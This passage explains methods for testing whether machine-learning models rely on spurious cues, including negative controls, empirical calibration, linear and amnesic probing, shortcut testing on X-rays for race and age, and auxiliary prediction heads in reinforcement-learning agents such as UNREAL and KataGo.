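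The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and his co-authors tried to eliminate the influence of cues such as the clinical site and the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, but with only marginal success, because the networks learned other patterns instead. The cues they removed may still have been important. If the site and the machine carry much the same information, removing either one will barely change the AUC, even if the two together explain most of it.

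Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, may not help. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with spurious saliency maps. Such a map can make a prediction seem to have an anatomical basis when it has none.

Chest X-rays contain similar information. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether American patients had public or private insurance, and reached AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.68 on two collections. According to an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, they used only images labelled as showing no disease and no medical devices, and only patients under 65, because older Americans get public insurance automatically. When they kept only one ninth of each image and blacked out the rest, the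 AUC was still between 0.61 and 0.65, depending on which part they kept. The cue is therefore spread across the image, unlike a chest drain, which someone could find and cover up.

Chen and colleagues argue that the networks did not simply infer insurance from age, sex and race, because models given only those three facts reached an AUC of at most 0.59. But these models received age in just three bands, the widest of which covered everyone under 40, and an image might reveal age more precisely. Insurance is also a less convincing negative control than beans, because poverty can affect the body in ways that an X-ray might show even when the report mentions no disease.

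### What a successful prediction implies

The bean result shows that the X-rays contain cues unrelated to knee disease, and that an ordinary network can learn them if trained to. It does not show that a network trained to diagnose osteoarthritis uses them. Hill and his co-authors acknowledge this limit, writing that their result "merely establishes potential".

The flu researchers applied one method of comparison to different periods, so a failure before the season counted directly against the result during the season. The knee researchers instead trained separate networks to predict bean and beer consumption, much as others trained separate detectors for chest drains, so their results did not directly test a diagnostic model. To test a particular diagnostic model, an investigator would leave it unchanged and check whether its scores are associated with eating beans among patients with equally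 severe osteoarthritis.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fracture and 19 other variables. The models predicted all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

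They then tested whether the fracture model depended on such variables. They paired each fracture image in the test set with an image without a fracture from a similar patient, matching on progressively more variables.

| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

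With all the variables matched, the model did no better than guessing, so it had been predicting fractures almost entirely from other facts about the patient and the hospital. Matching only on age and sex would not have revealed this. Matching on all the variables together also avoids the problem of overlapping cues that arose in the knee study.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's hip fracture model. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random selection and after matching. The comparison isn't exact, because this model came from different data, with fewer variables available for matching. It had also learned from about twice as many images, at higher resolution and cropped to the hip joint. The weaker model had only 572 training images with fractures and received only a ten-number summary of each image. The scanner was the best single predictor of eight of those ten numbers,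 so the design encouraged the model to rely on the scanner. The scanner was easy to predict from an X-ray, which was a reason to run the matching test, but researchers couldn't have predicted the test's result from that alone.

### False alarms

A model may predict a control outcome even when its main result is sound. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that an association with the control may come from measurement error, missing data or the way people entered the study, and these problems need not affect the main outcome. For example, if staff at one clinical centre recorded answers about diet differently, a network could predict those answers by recognising the centre. This would not cast doubt on the osteoarthritis diagnoses if a single team had read all the X-rays. Even a bias that does affect the main outcome may be too small to matter.

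The control may also have a real connection with the supposed cause. *Beer and wine consumption and risk of knee or hip osteoarthritis* (Muthuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,001 British patients with severe knee osteoarthritis with 933 people who had no osteoarthritis in their knees or hips. After adjustment for factors such as age, weight and injuries, the odds of knee osteoarthritis were 1.93 times as high for people who drank at least 20 half-pints of beer a week as for those who drank none. If beer damages knees, a knee X-ray contains some real medical information about beer drinking.

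Other evidence is mixed. *Increased alcohol intake is associated with radiographic severity* studied 2,429 Koreans using a gene variant that influences how much people drink. Because people don't choose their genes, this method is less vulnerable to confounding by lifestyle. Men with the variant linked to heavier drinking had worse-looking knees on X-rays, but women with it did not. *No association between alcohol consumption and hip osteoarthritis* (Patel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found no link in 87,585 American adults, though it looked at hips rather than knees.

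Even if the link is real, it is too weak to explain the beer result. In the unadjusted figures from Muthuri and colleagues, 53% of people who drank no beer had knee osteoarthritis, compared with 51% of beer drinkers. A network that diagnosed the disease perfectly but used no other information would therefore predict who avoids beer with an AUC of only about 0.51. The X-rays might show other effects of drinking, but most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.73 probably comes from cues such as sex and location. Beans are still the safer control, because there is no obvious reason to expect them to affect knees.

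### Missed biases

A control can also miss a bias it does not share. For example, the cataract test might catch a model that relies on age but would probably miss one that relies on chest drains.

Biases can also cancel out. Suppose frailty makes unvaccinated people 20% more likely to have some minor illness, but vaccinated people see their doctors more often, so each case is 20% more likely to enter their records. The recorded rates of the illness will be equal, so the two groups will look comparable. But deaths are recorded whether or not people see their doctors, so frailty will still distort the comparison of death rates.

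Núñez and Matthews (2025) recommend detecting differences in recording with a control outcome that comes to medical attention in the same way as the main outcome (*Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*). For a study of major strokes, they suggest major fractures from accidents, provided that the treatment doesn't affect fracture risk. Both require immediate hospital care, so they are about equally likely to be recorded.

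The same bias may affect a control outcome only weakly. In the flu study, vaccinated people's relative risk of pneumonia admission after the season was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.07. An investigator who used only this control might have concluded that vaccinated and unvaccinated people were equally healthy. Yet vaccinated people's relative risk of death over the same period was 0.74, with a confidence interval that clearly excluded 1.

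Bots and colleagues add that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that make real effects look smaller, such as errors in recording who received a treatment. These errors tend to hide associations, and a negative control should have none to hide. A positive control, where the true effect is known, can be more useful. Similarly, if a neural network can't predict who eats beans, the images may contain no cue, or the network may have learned badly. Training it to identify the clinical centre would help show which.

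### Calibration with many controls

Any single control can mislead, so some researchers use dozens. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared 17 treatments for depression using four large databases of American insurance claims. They chose 52 outcomes that none of the treatments should cause, including ingrown nails and gallstones, and estimated a hazard ratio for each. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The true ratio for these controls should be 1, so the spread of the estimates shows how large the method's errors tend to be.

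The simplest version of empirical calibration works on the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which should be 0 for every control. If control i has an estimate yᵢ with standard error sᵢ, the method assumes that

yᵢ ~ Normal(μ, σ² + sᵢ²)

Here μ is the average bias, σ measures how much the bias varies from one outcome to another, and sᵢ accounts for chance. After estimating μ and σ from the controls, the researchers can test a new estimate y with standard error s by calculating

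z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

An ordinary test uses y/s instead, which amounts to assuming that there is no bias at all.

For example, suppose the controls have an average hazard ratio of 1.1 (μ is about 0.095) and σ is 0.15. A study finds a hazard ratio of 1.35 for a side effect, with a standard error of 0.10. The ordinary test gives z = 3.0 and a p-value of 0.003, which looks like strong evidence. The calibrated test gives z = 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.26, because errors of this size are common with this method even when the treatment has no effect.

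Schuemie and colleagues calibrated confidence intervals as well as p-values. This also required controls with known effects, which they made by adding simulated cases to the negative controls until the true hazard ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4. When they compared the risk of stroke under two antidepressants, duloxetine and sertraline, calibration changed the result only from 1.13 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.61) to 1.11 (0.77 to 1.62). Across all the comparisons with enough data, calibration raised the share with little disagreement between the four databases from 58% to 83%. Some of this increase probably occurred because calibration usually widens the intervals, and estimates with wider intervals are less likely to conflict.

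The method assumes that the biases in the controls and in the outcome of interest come from the same distribution, though they need not be equal. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain of this, and one of their results suggests that the assumption can fail. Five randomised trials had found that the antidepressant bupropion causes fewer sexual problems than several alternatives. But in one database, the calibrated hazard ratio for reduced libido with bupropion compared with sertraline was 1.43 (interval 1.09 to 1.89). Guidelines recommend bupropion for patients who have had sexual side effects from other drugs, so many of the people taking it may have had such problems already. This would strongly bias a comparison of libido but would not affect control outcomes such as ingrown nails or gallstones, so the controls did little to reveal it.

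Bots and colleagues warn that calibration also makes real effects harder to detect, because it adds uncertainty to every estimate. In the invented example, the side effect might be real even though the calibrated test does not detect it.

A similar approach could help judge claims that a network has discovered something new in medical images. Researchers could train the same type of network on dozens of implausible outcomes, such as answers to questions about food, and see what AUCs it typically reaches. The two results for knees show that an AUC of 0.70 for a newly claimed trait would not be impressive by itself, since the network did better than that on beer. But the outcomes probably would not share a single distribution here either. Beer drinking probably differs between men and women more than bean eating does, so a fair comparison would need control outcomes related to sex, clinical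 centre and other known cues about as strongly as the new trait is.

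## Whether a model uses what can be read out of it

The knee X-ray study showed that networks can learn to predict what patients eat, but it did not show that a diagnostic network would use the same cues. This difference between having information and using it matters more when the information is a patient's race, because a diagnosis that depends on race could harm people the health system already treats worse.

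### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assume that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even when the test images came from a different hospital system. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

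The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. One ninth of the image was usually enough, so the cue is spread across the image, like the one for insurance type.

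Race is harder to predict from some other images, such as ultrasound videos of the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, but they were worse at predicting race, and their race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The paper suggests that these networks relied on known confounders.

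Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models make different errors for patients of different races. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, so the high AUCs, like those for beans and beer, show only what the images contain. Together, these findings don't establish that diagnostic models recognise race and that this affects their diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but they also acknowledge that their study established no new disparities.

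### Reading race from a diagnostic model

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) froze a network trained on CheXpert to detect 14 conditions and trained a new last layer as a probe for race. They then attached the same kind of probe to three other frozen networks.

| Frozen network | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
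|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs was never trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis. Yet the probe predicted race from it about as well as from the diagnostic network. Even the untrained network preserved enough of the image for a probe to do much better than chance. An AUC of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that the diagnostic network had learned anything about race.

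A model can also encode information that it doesn't use. In Caruana and de Sa's artificial problem, a network that predicts A + B has to decode both A and B. A probe could then read A − B from the network's internal state, although changing A − B while keeping A + B fixed wouldn't change the network's output. More generally, suppose the last layer of a diagnostic network computes a weighted sum w·h of the internal state h, and a linear probe for race computes another, v·h. If w and v are perpendicular, moving h in the direction v changes the probe's prediction but not the diagnosis.

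Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses race. They compared error rates before and after resampling the test images so that racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Before resampling, the model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with disease in CheXpert as having "no finding", compared with 20% of White patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%. But a gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the model detected in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected White patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race but did not rule it out, because some statistical tests showed an association between race and the model's outputs.

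### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may come partly from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the model. They used ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

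They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo represents grammar. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

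The surveys, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still present control tasks as a standard check. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random tags. Its probe reached 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies the word already contains what is needed to look up the word's tag, so the control task doesn't fully separate the probe from the model.

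For X-rays, the untrained network provides a similar baseline. The probe's AUC for race was only 0.05 to 0.11 higher on the diagnostic network than on the one with random weights.

### Removing information to see if it matters

A more direct approach is to remove the information and see whether the model's output changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's internal state, and then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the altered state to BERT's original last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

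Deleting many directions could damage any model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common answer | BERT's accuracy after removal | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
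| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could read both parts of speech and the starts of phrases from BERT's internal state. Removing the part-of-speech information ruined BERT's predictions, but removing the information about where phrases start made no difference. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal across the properties tested, though there were only six.

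The result for phrases depends on the setting. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random deletion did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in layers before the point where the researchers intervened, and the method removes only what a linear probe can find.

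Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the removed property and retrained its last layer. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the loss of that property could explain most of the damage. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other useful information too.

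### Shortcut testing

A medical model may be right to use an attribute such as age, which affects the risk of many diseases, so showing that the model uses it does not show a fault. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes a model's fairness without considerably improving its accuracy.

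They began with ordinary networks trained to detect effusion in the NIH X-rays. A probe on the frozen network predicted patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age, but much less than the images contain.

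To measure unfairness, they fitted two curves to the network's yes-or-no predictions:

log-odds of a flag, patients with effusion = a₁ + b₁ × age

log-odds of a flag, patients without effusion = a₀ + b₀ × age

Unfairness is the average of |b₁| and |b₀|. It is zero if neither the rate of correct detections nor the rate of false alarms changes with age. A value of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade of age, since e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105. The ordinary effusion networks had an unfairness of 0.011.

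Like the two-hospital comparison, this measure can wrongly flag a sound model, for example if effusions look different in older patients. Shortcut testing avoids much of this problem by varying how strongly the network encodes age while keeping the patients the same. If unfairness changes with the encoding, the appearance of the disease can't fully explain the unfairness.

The test adds a second head that predicts age from the shared layers. In each training step, the shared parameters θ move in the direction

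−(∇L_effusion + λ ∇L_age)

where ∇L is the gradient of a loss, the direction in which changing θ would increase that loss fastest. The age head always tries to predict age as well as it can, but λ controls its influence on the shared layers. If λ is positive, they learn to make age easier to predict. If λ is zero, the age head has no effect on them, as in ordinary training. If λ is negative, they learn to make age harder to predict, a technique called gradient reversal.

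Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 values of λ between −0.1 and 0.1. They wanted a range of models, including some that were deliberately worse, whereas Makar and colleagues used an auxiliary label to train a better model. After training, Brown and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear probe to predict age. They then calculated the rank correlation, ρ, between the probe's error and the network's unfairness.

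A larger error means the network encodes less about age. If encoding age causes unfairness, networks with larger errors should be fairer, and ρ should be negative.

The researchers ran the test on three versions of the data. For the biased version, they preferentially removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced version, they removed patients until the two groups had almost the same average age.

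| Data | Average age with and without effusion | AUC, ordinary network | Unfairness, ordinary network | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 and 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 55.8 and 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 and 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The test found a weak link in the original data, a strong one in the biased data and no significant link in the balanced data, as a working test should. Judged by AUC, however, the networks trained on biased data looked best, because their test images had the same link between age and effusion. On the biased data, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness and lowered the AUC only slightly.

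### Equal encoding, unequal fairness

The clearest evidence against relying on probes comes from comparing networks that encode age equally well. Brown and colleagues selected networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Average unfairness was 0.0016 (about 1.6% per decade) for the 24 trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (about 47% per decade) for the 43 trained on biased data. The highest unfairness in the balanced group was 0.0035, below the lowest in the biased group, 0.0335.

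A probe would give nearly the same result for both groups, although one was 24 times as unfair as the other. They probably differ in fairness because age helps predict effusion in the biased data, so training gives it weight in the final prediction. Age helps little in the balanced data, and the network can encode it without using it.

### Race and enlarged hearts

Brown and colleagues also applied the test to race, using CheXpert X-rays and a network that detects an enlarged heart. In the data, 19.8% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had this label. Here they measured encoding by a probe's AUC for race, which rises with more encoding, so a shortcut should produce a positive correlation between encoding and unfairness. The correlation was positive (ρ = 0.469, p < 0.001). Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate, so good diagnosis did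 not require the unfairness.

This is much better evidence for the suspicion raised by Gichoya and colleagues than the ability to predict race is, because the researchers changed the encoding of race and found that unfairness changed with it. But they studied one condition in one collection of images, so the result doesn't show that every chest X-ray model uses race.

### Acne and age

A third test used photographs from 12,027 skin cases. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and a probe could predict age from the network with an error of 9.6 years, compared with 13.3 for guessing the average age. The network was also much worse at detecting acne in older patients. Its unfairness was between 0.058 and 0.076, higher than for the ordinary X-ray networks trained on biased data. The network therefore appeared to be using age as a shortcut.

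Yet changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on unfairness (ρ = −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the main cause of the unfairness. Perhaps acne looks different in older people and the network had too few examples, or the labels for older people were less reliable. If so, removing information about age would not solve the problem, but collecting more photographs of older patients with acne might.

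However, the correlation for acne is close to the −0.224 that they counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. With roughly a hundred networks in each test, a difference this small could easily arise by chance. Over much of the middle of its range, λ also had little effect on how well the acne network encoded age. It is therefore safer to say that the test found no clear shortcut than that it ruled one out.

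### Limits of shortcut testing

The test worked well in a simulation with handwritten digits, where a coloured square was the possible shortcut. It gave 3 false alarms in 50 trials where colour and label were nearly unrelated, about as many as expected by chance, and detected the shortcut in all 50 trials where the correlation was strong.

Among networks that detected any abnormality in the original NIH X-rays, however, those that encoded age better tended to be fairer, and the correlation was significant. Brown and colleagues suggest that these networks made too little use of age. Training them to ignore it could have made them less fair.

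A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does. If unfairness rose from 0.0100 to 0.0101 in perfect step with the encoding of age, ρ would be −1, although the change would hardly matter to patients. The researchers acknowledge that their test detects whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is. They also excluded effusion networks with an AUC below 0.8, a threshold they call arbitrary. And because their measure of unfairness is based on a steady rise or fall with age, it could miss a model that does badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients.

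Like Makar and colleagues' training method, the test requires naming a suspected attribute and labeling every patient for it. It also examines newly trained networks rather than the one a hospital uses. Elazar and colleagues rejected gradient reversal because they wanted to study the original model. The networks trained with λ = 0 resemble the original, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that networks differing only in random seed can behave differently. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it, let alone 125 times.

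The hardest problem is that changing how a network encodes age may also change how it encodes other things. Suppose older patients are more often too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine. Training a network to remove information about age would then also tend to remove information about the type of machine. If unfairness fell, the network could have been using the machine type as a shortcut, rather than age. Researchers could look for this by probing each network for machine type as well as age, but they can only check variables they have recorded.

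### Auditing a finished model

Some newer methods work without retraining the model. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) extends shortcut testing to frozen foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to particular tasks. It erases an attribute from the model's internal state, much as amnesic probing does, and controls for age by comparing patients of similar ages. It also checks whether age is still readable after an erasure that is guaranteed only to defeat linear probes.

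Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine 20 detection methods in one software package. The package works on a model's internal states without access to the rest of the model, and looks for

I(E; A | Y) > 0

where E is the internal state, A is an attribute such as race, and Y is the diagnosis. I is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the internal state reveals nothing about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis. This is still a test of encoding. The networks trained on balanced data in the age experiment would fail it, because a probe could predict age from them, although they were almost perfectly fair. Cajas and colleagues themselves warn that detecting an attribute does not necessarily mean that the model relies on it.

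They tested 13 of the methods on X-rays and count how many agree that an attribute is present. But three of the 13 always raised an alarm on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Leaving those out makes the results much less striking:

| Attribute and X-ray collection | Alarms from all 13 methods | Alarms without the three unreliable methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, CheXpert | 6–8 | 3–5 of 10 |
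| Age and race, CheXpert | 6–7 | 3–4 of 10 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR | 5–6 | 2–3 of 10 |
| Age and race, MIMIC-CXR | 5 | 2 of 10 |

Even the lower counts may be too high. A fourth method often raised alarms on the X-rays, but it also raised them on all the shortcut-free data when the internal state had 512 dimensions. At least one of the X-ray models has an internal state with 768 dimensions.

The package's probes detected sex but not race, while some other methods detected both. Cajas and colleagues infer that the models encode race in a way that linear probes can't easily detect, so an audit based only on such probes could miss it. A shortage of data could also explain the failure. Glocker and colleagues predicted race with a linear layer on the same collections, but they had 76,205 CheXpert images for training, whereas the package's tests used at most 2,000 X-rays from each collection.

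### Finding where a shortcut appears

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which tries to find where in an image a shortcut lies. An investigator has to name an attribute, such as sex, but doesn't need to know in advance which parts of the image reveal it or whether those parts differ between patients.

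The method compares the finished model with two others. One learns the same diagnosis from data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are unrelated, and the other learns to predict the attribute. For each image, software estimates how much every square of a grid contributed to each model's prediction and ranks the squares. Let u, v and w be the rankings for the finished model, the attribute model and the balanced diagnostic model. The method subtracts from u and v whatever a linear formula can predict from w, then correlates the remainders:

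ρ_shortcut = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w))

A positive value means that the finished model and the attribute model emphasise similar parts of the image, more than the balanced model would lead us to expect. The method then groups images with similar patterns. Its predecessor, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), produced one map for the whole dataset, which could hide a cue that mattered only for some images.

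Achara and colleagues tested the method on shortcuts they had planted. In one dataset, 90% of the X-rays with effusion came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. The shortcut patterns appeared mainly around the breast shadow and in lower areas outside the lungs, while the patterns for the diagnosis appeared in the lungs.

They then weakened the model's internal state in the shortcut areas and strengthened it in the diagnostic areas. In a vision transformer, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of patients shrank from 36.9 to 24.1 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by 3.2 points. Weakening randomly shuffled areas did not change the gap on average. In ResNet50, the main intervention hardly changed the gap. Strengthening the diagnostic areas could have produced some of the vision transformer's gain, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut.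 The researchers caution against treating their maps as proof of what caused a prediction.

The maps also add less because the method needs a balanced diagnostic model. In the X-ray test, the balanced vision transformer had a gap of 10 points, compared with 37 for the finished one, so comparing their error rates would already have exposed the problem. The maps can still help an investigator decide which images to inspect. When the researchers used the groups to pick the riskiest fifth of the test images, that fifth contained well over a fifth of the model's errors.

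## Extra predictions in reinforcement learning

A model that reads X-rays makes one prediction per image, but a model trained by reinforcement learning, called an agent, makes a series of decisions that affect what it sees next. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. It then receives a reward, a number it is trained to maximise over time. A value function predicts the total future reward from a given situation, usually giving later rewards less weight.

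In reinforcement learning, the agent's main target is reward, but a high total reward doesn't show how the agent earned it. Auxiliary targets are easy to find because whatever happens next can serve as a label.

### Predicting signals other than reward

In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) extended the value function to signals other than reward. A general value function is

q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[r(S_{t+1}) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)]

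The agent starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the policy π. At each step, r is added to the total, and the function γ gives the probability that the prediction continues for another step. When it ends at time T, z is added. If γ is constant and z is zero, the prediction is the expected discounted sum of r, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before. An ordinary value function is the special case where r is the reward.

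For example, we can predict how many more moves a game will last by setting r to 1 for every move and z to 0. Sutton and colleagues had a mobile robot learn to predict how many time steps it would take to reach an obstacle if it kept driving forward. In this case r is again 1, π is to always drive forward, and the prediction ends when the front sensor detects something close. The robot also learned to predict how long it would take to stop spinning. This prediction became accurate on carpet, then adapted when the researchers lifted the robot into the air and later put it on a wooden floor. Anyone can check such predictions against what happens next.

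A prediction can show what an agent is going to do only if π, the policy in the question, is the agent's own policy. The answer to "How soon would the robot hit the wall if it drove forward?" gives information about the room, but not about whether the robot will drive forward.

### Extra tasks that speed up learning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) used extra predictions to help an agent learn. Their agent, UNREAL, uses one shared network to learn a policy, a value function and three additional tasks.

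In pixel control, the researchers divide the central part of the screen into a 20-by-20 grid. For each cell, a head learns how much the pixels would change if the agent tried to change them as much as possible. In reward prediction, the network sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare, so the researchers choose the training examples to make half of them lead to a reward. In value replay, the value function trains again on stored recent experience. The combined loss is

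L = L_base + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_c + λ_RP L_RP

where L_base is the loss of the original agent, L_VR is for value replay, L_c is for pixel control in cell c, L_RP is for reward prediction, and each λ is a weight.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of a three-dimensional game that involved collecting fruit, exploring mazes and tagging opponents. The base agent averaged 54% of an expert human's score, and UNREAL averaged 87%. The median rose from 45% to 92%. These scores come from the best three of 50 training settings. UNREAL matched the base agent's best performance with about a tenth as much experience. Only the median score more than doubled, although the paper says the average did.

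The choice of extra task mattered. On maze levels, training the network to reconstruct the whole image sped up learning at first but lowered the final score. The researchers suspect that this training focused too much on parts of the image unrelated to reward.

UNREAL's extra heads reveal little about the agent's goals. The pixel control head predicts what would happen under policies that the agent never follows, so it shows what the agent could change on the screen but not what it will change. The reward head predicts when a reward is coming but doesn't show which feature of the scene that prediction is based on.

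### Depth, revisited places and position

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) chose extra targets that seem more closely related to navigation. Their agents moved through mazes where apples were worth 1 point, strawberries 2 and the goal 10. One extra head predicted depth, the distance to the surfaces in view, on a coarse 4-by-16 grid. Another predicted loop closure, which is whether the agent had returned to an earlier location.

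Depth prediction made learning much faster, as measured by the area under the learning curve, which is larger if an agent learns sooner or reaches a higher score. In a small maze where the goal moved between episodes, the area rose from 45.5 to 71.1, and in a large maze with a fixed goal it rose from 59.9 to 157.6. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the agent without the depth head learned from capped rewards, which made an apple look as valuable as the goal. Without the cap, its training tended to become unstable. Depth information helped more as a prediction target than as an input, as the extra information did in the pneumonia work.

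Mirowski and colleagues also trained a probe to read each agent's position from its internal state. In most mazes, agents whose position was easier to read also scored higher. An I-shaped maze, with the goal hidden in one of four arms, was an exception:

| Agent in the I-shaped maze | Position read correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.2% | 102 |
| One memory layer | 87.8% | 203 |
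| Two memory layers, depth and loop-closure heads | 68.5% | 252 |
| Two memory layers, depth head | 62.3% | 269 |

The best agent's position was harder for a probe to read than that of an agent with a much lower score. Mirowski and colleagues suggest this is because the maze is symmetrical. The same moves, such as going straight and then turning left twice, lead to the goal in two opposite arms, so a good policy doesn't need to distinguish them. Their plots of the agents' internal states support this. The states formed four clusters in the agent with one memory layer, one for each goal location, but only two main clusters in an agent with two layers. A low probe score can therefore mean that an agent has left out information it doesn't need.

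### A forecast of the Go board

Some extra predictions are easier for people to interpret. In Go, two players place stones on a board, and at the end each player gets a point for every position they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its main heads suggest moves and predict who will win. Other heads predict the final score and who will own each position at the end.

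Wu added these heads because an ownership target shows which parts of the board the network misjudged, which a lost game alone doesn't. In shorter training runs, removing the ownership and score targets lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,139, a gap at which the stronger version would win about 75% of games. Without these targets, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

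A person can look at the ownership map beside the win probability and see which areas KataGo expects each side to hold. Under the rules of Go, adding up the expected ownership of every point on the board and adjusting for the bonus should give the expected score. If this total doesn't match the score head's prediction, at least one of the heads is wrong.

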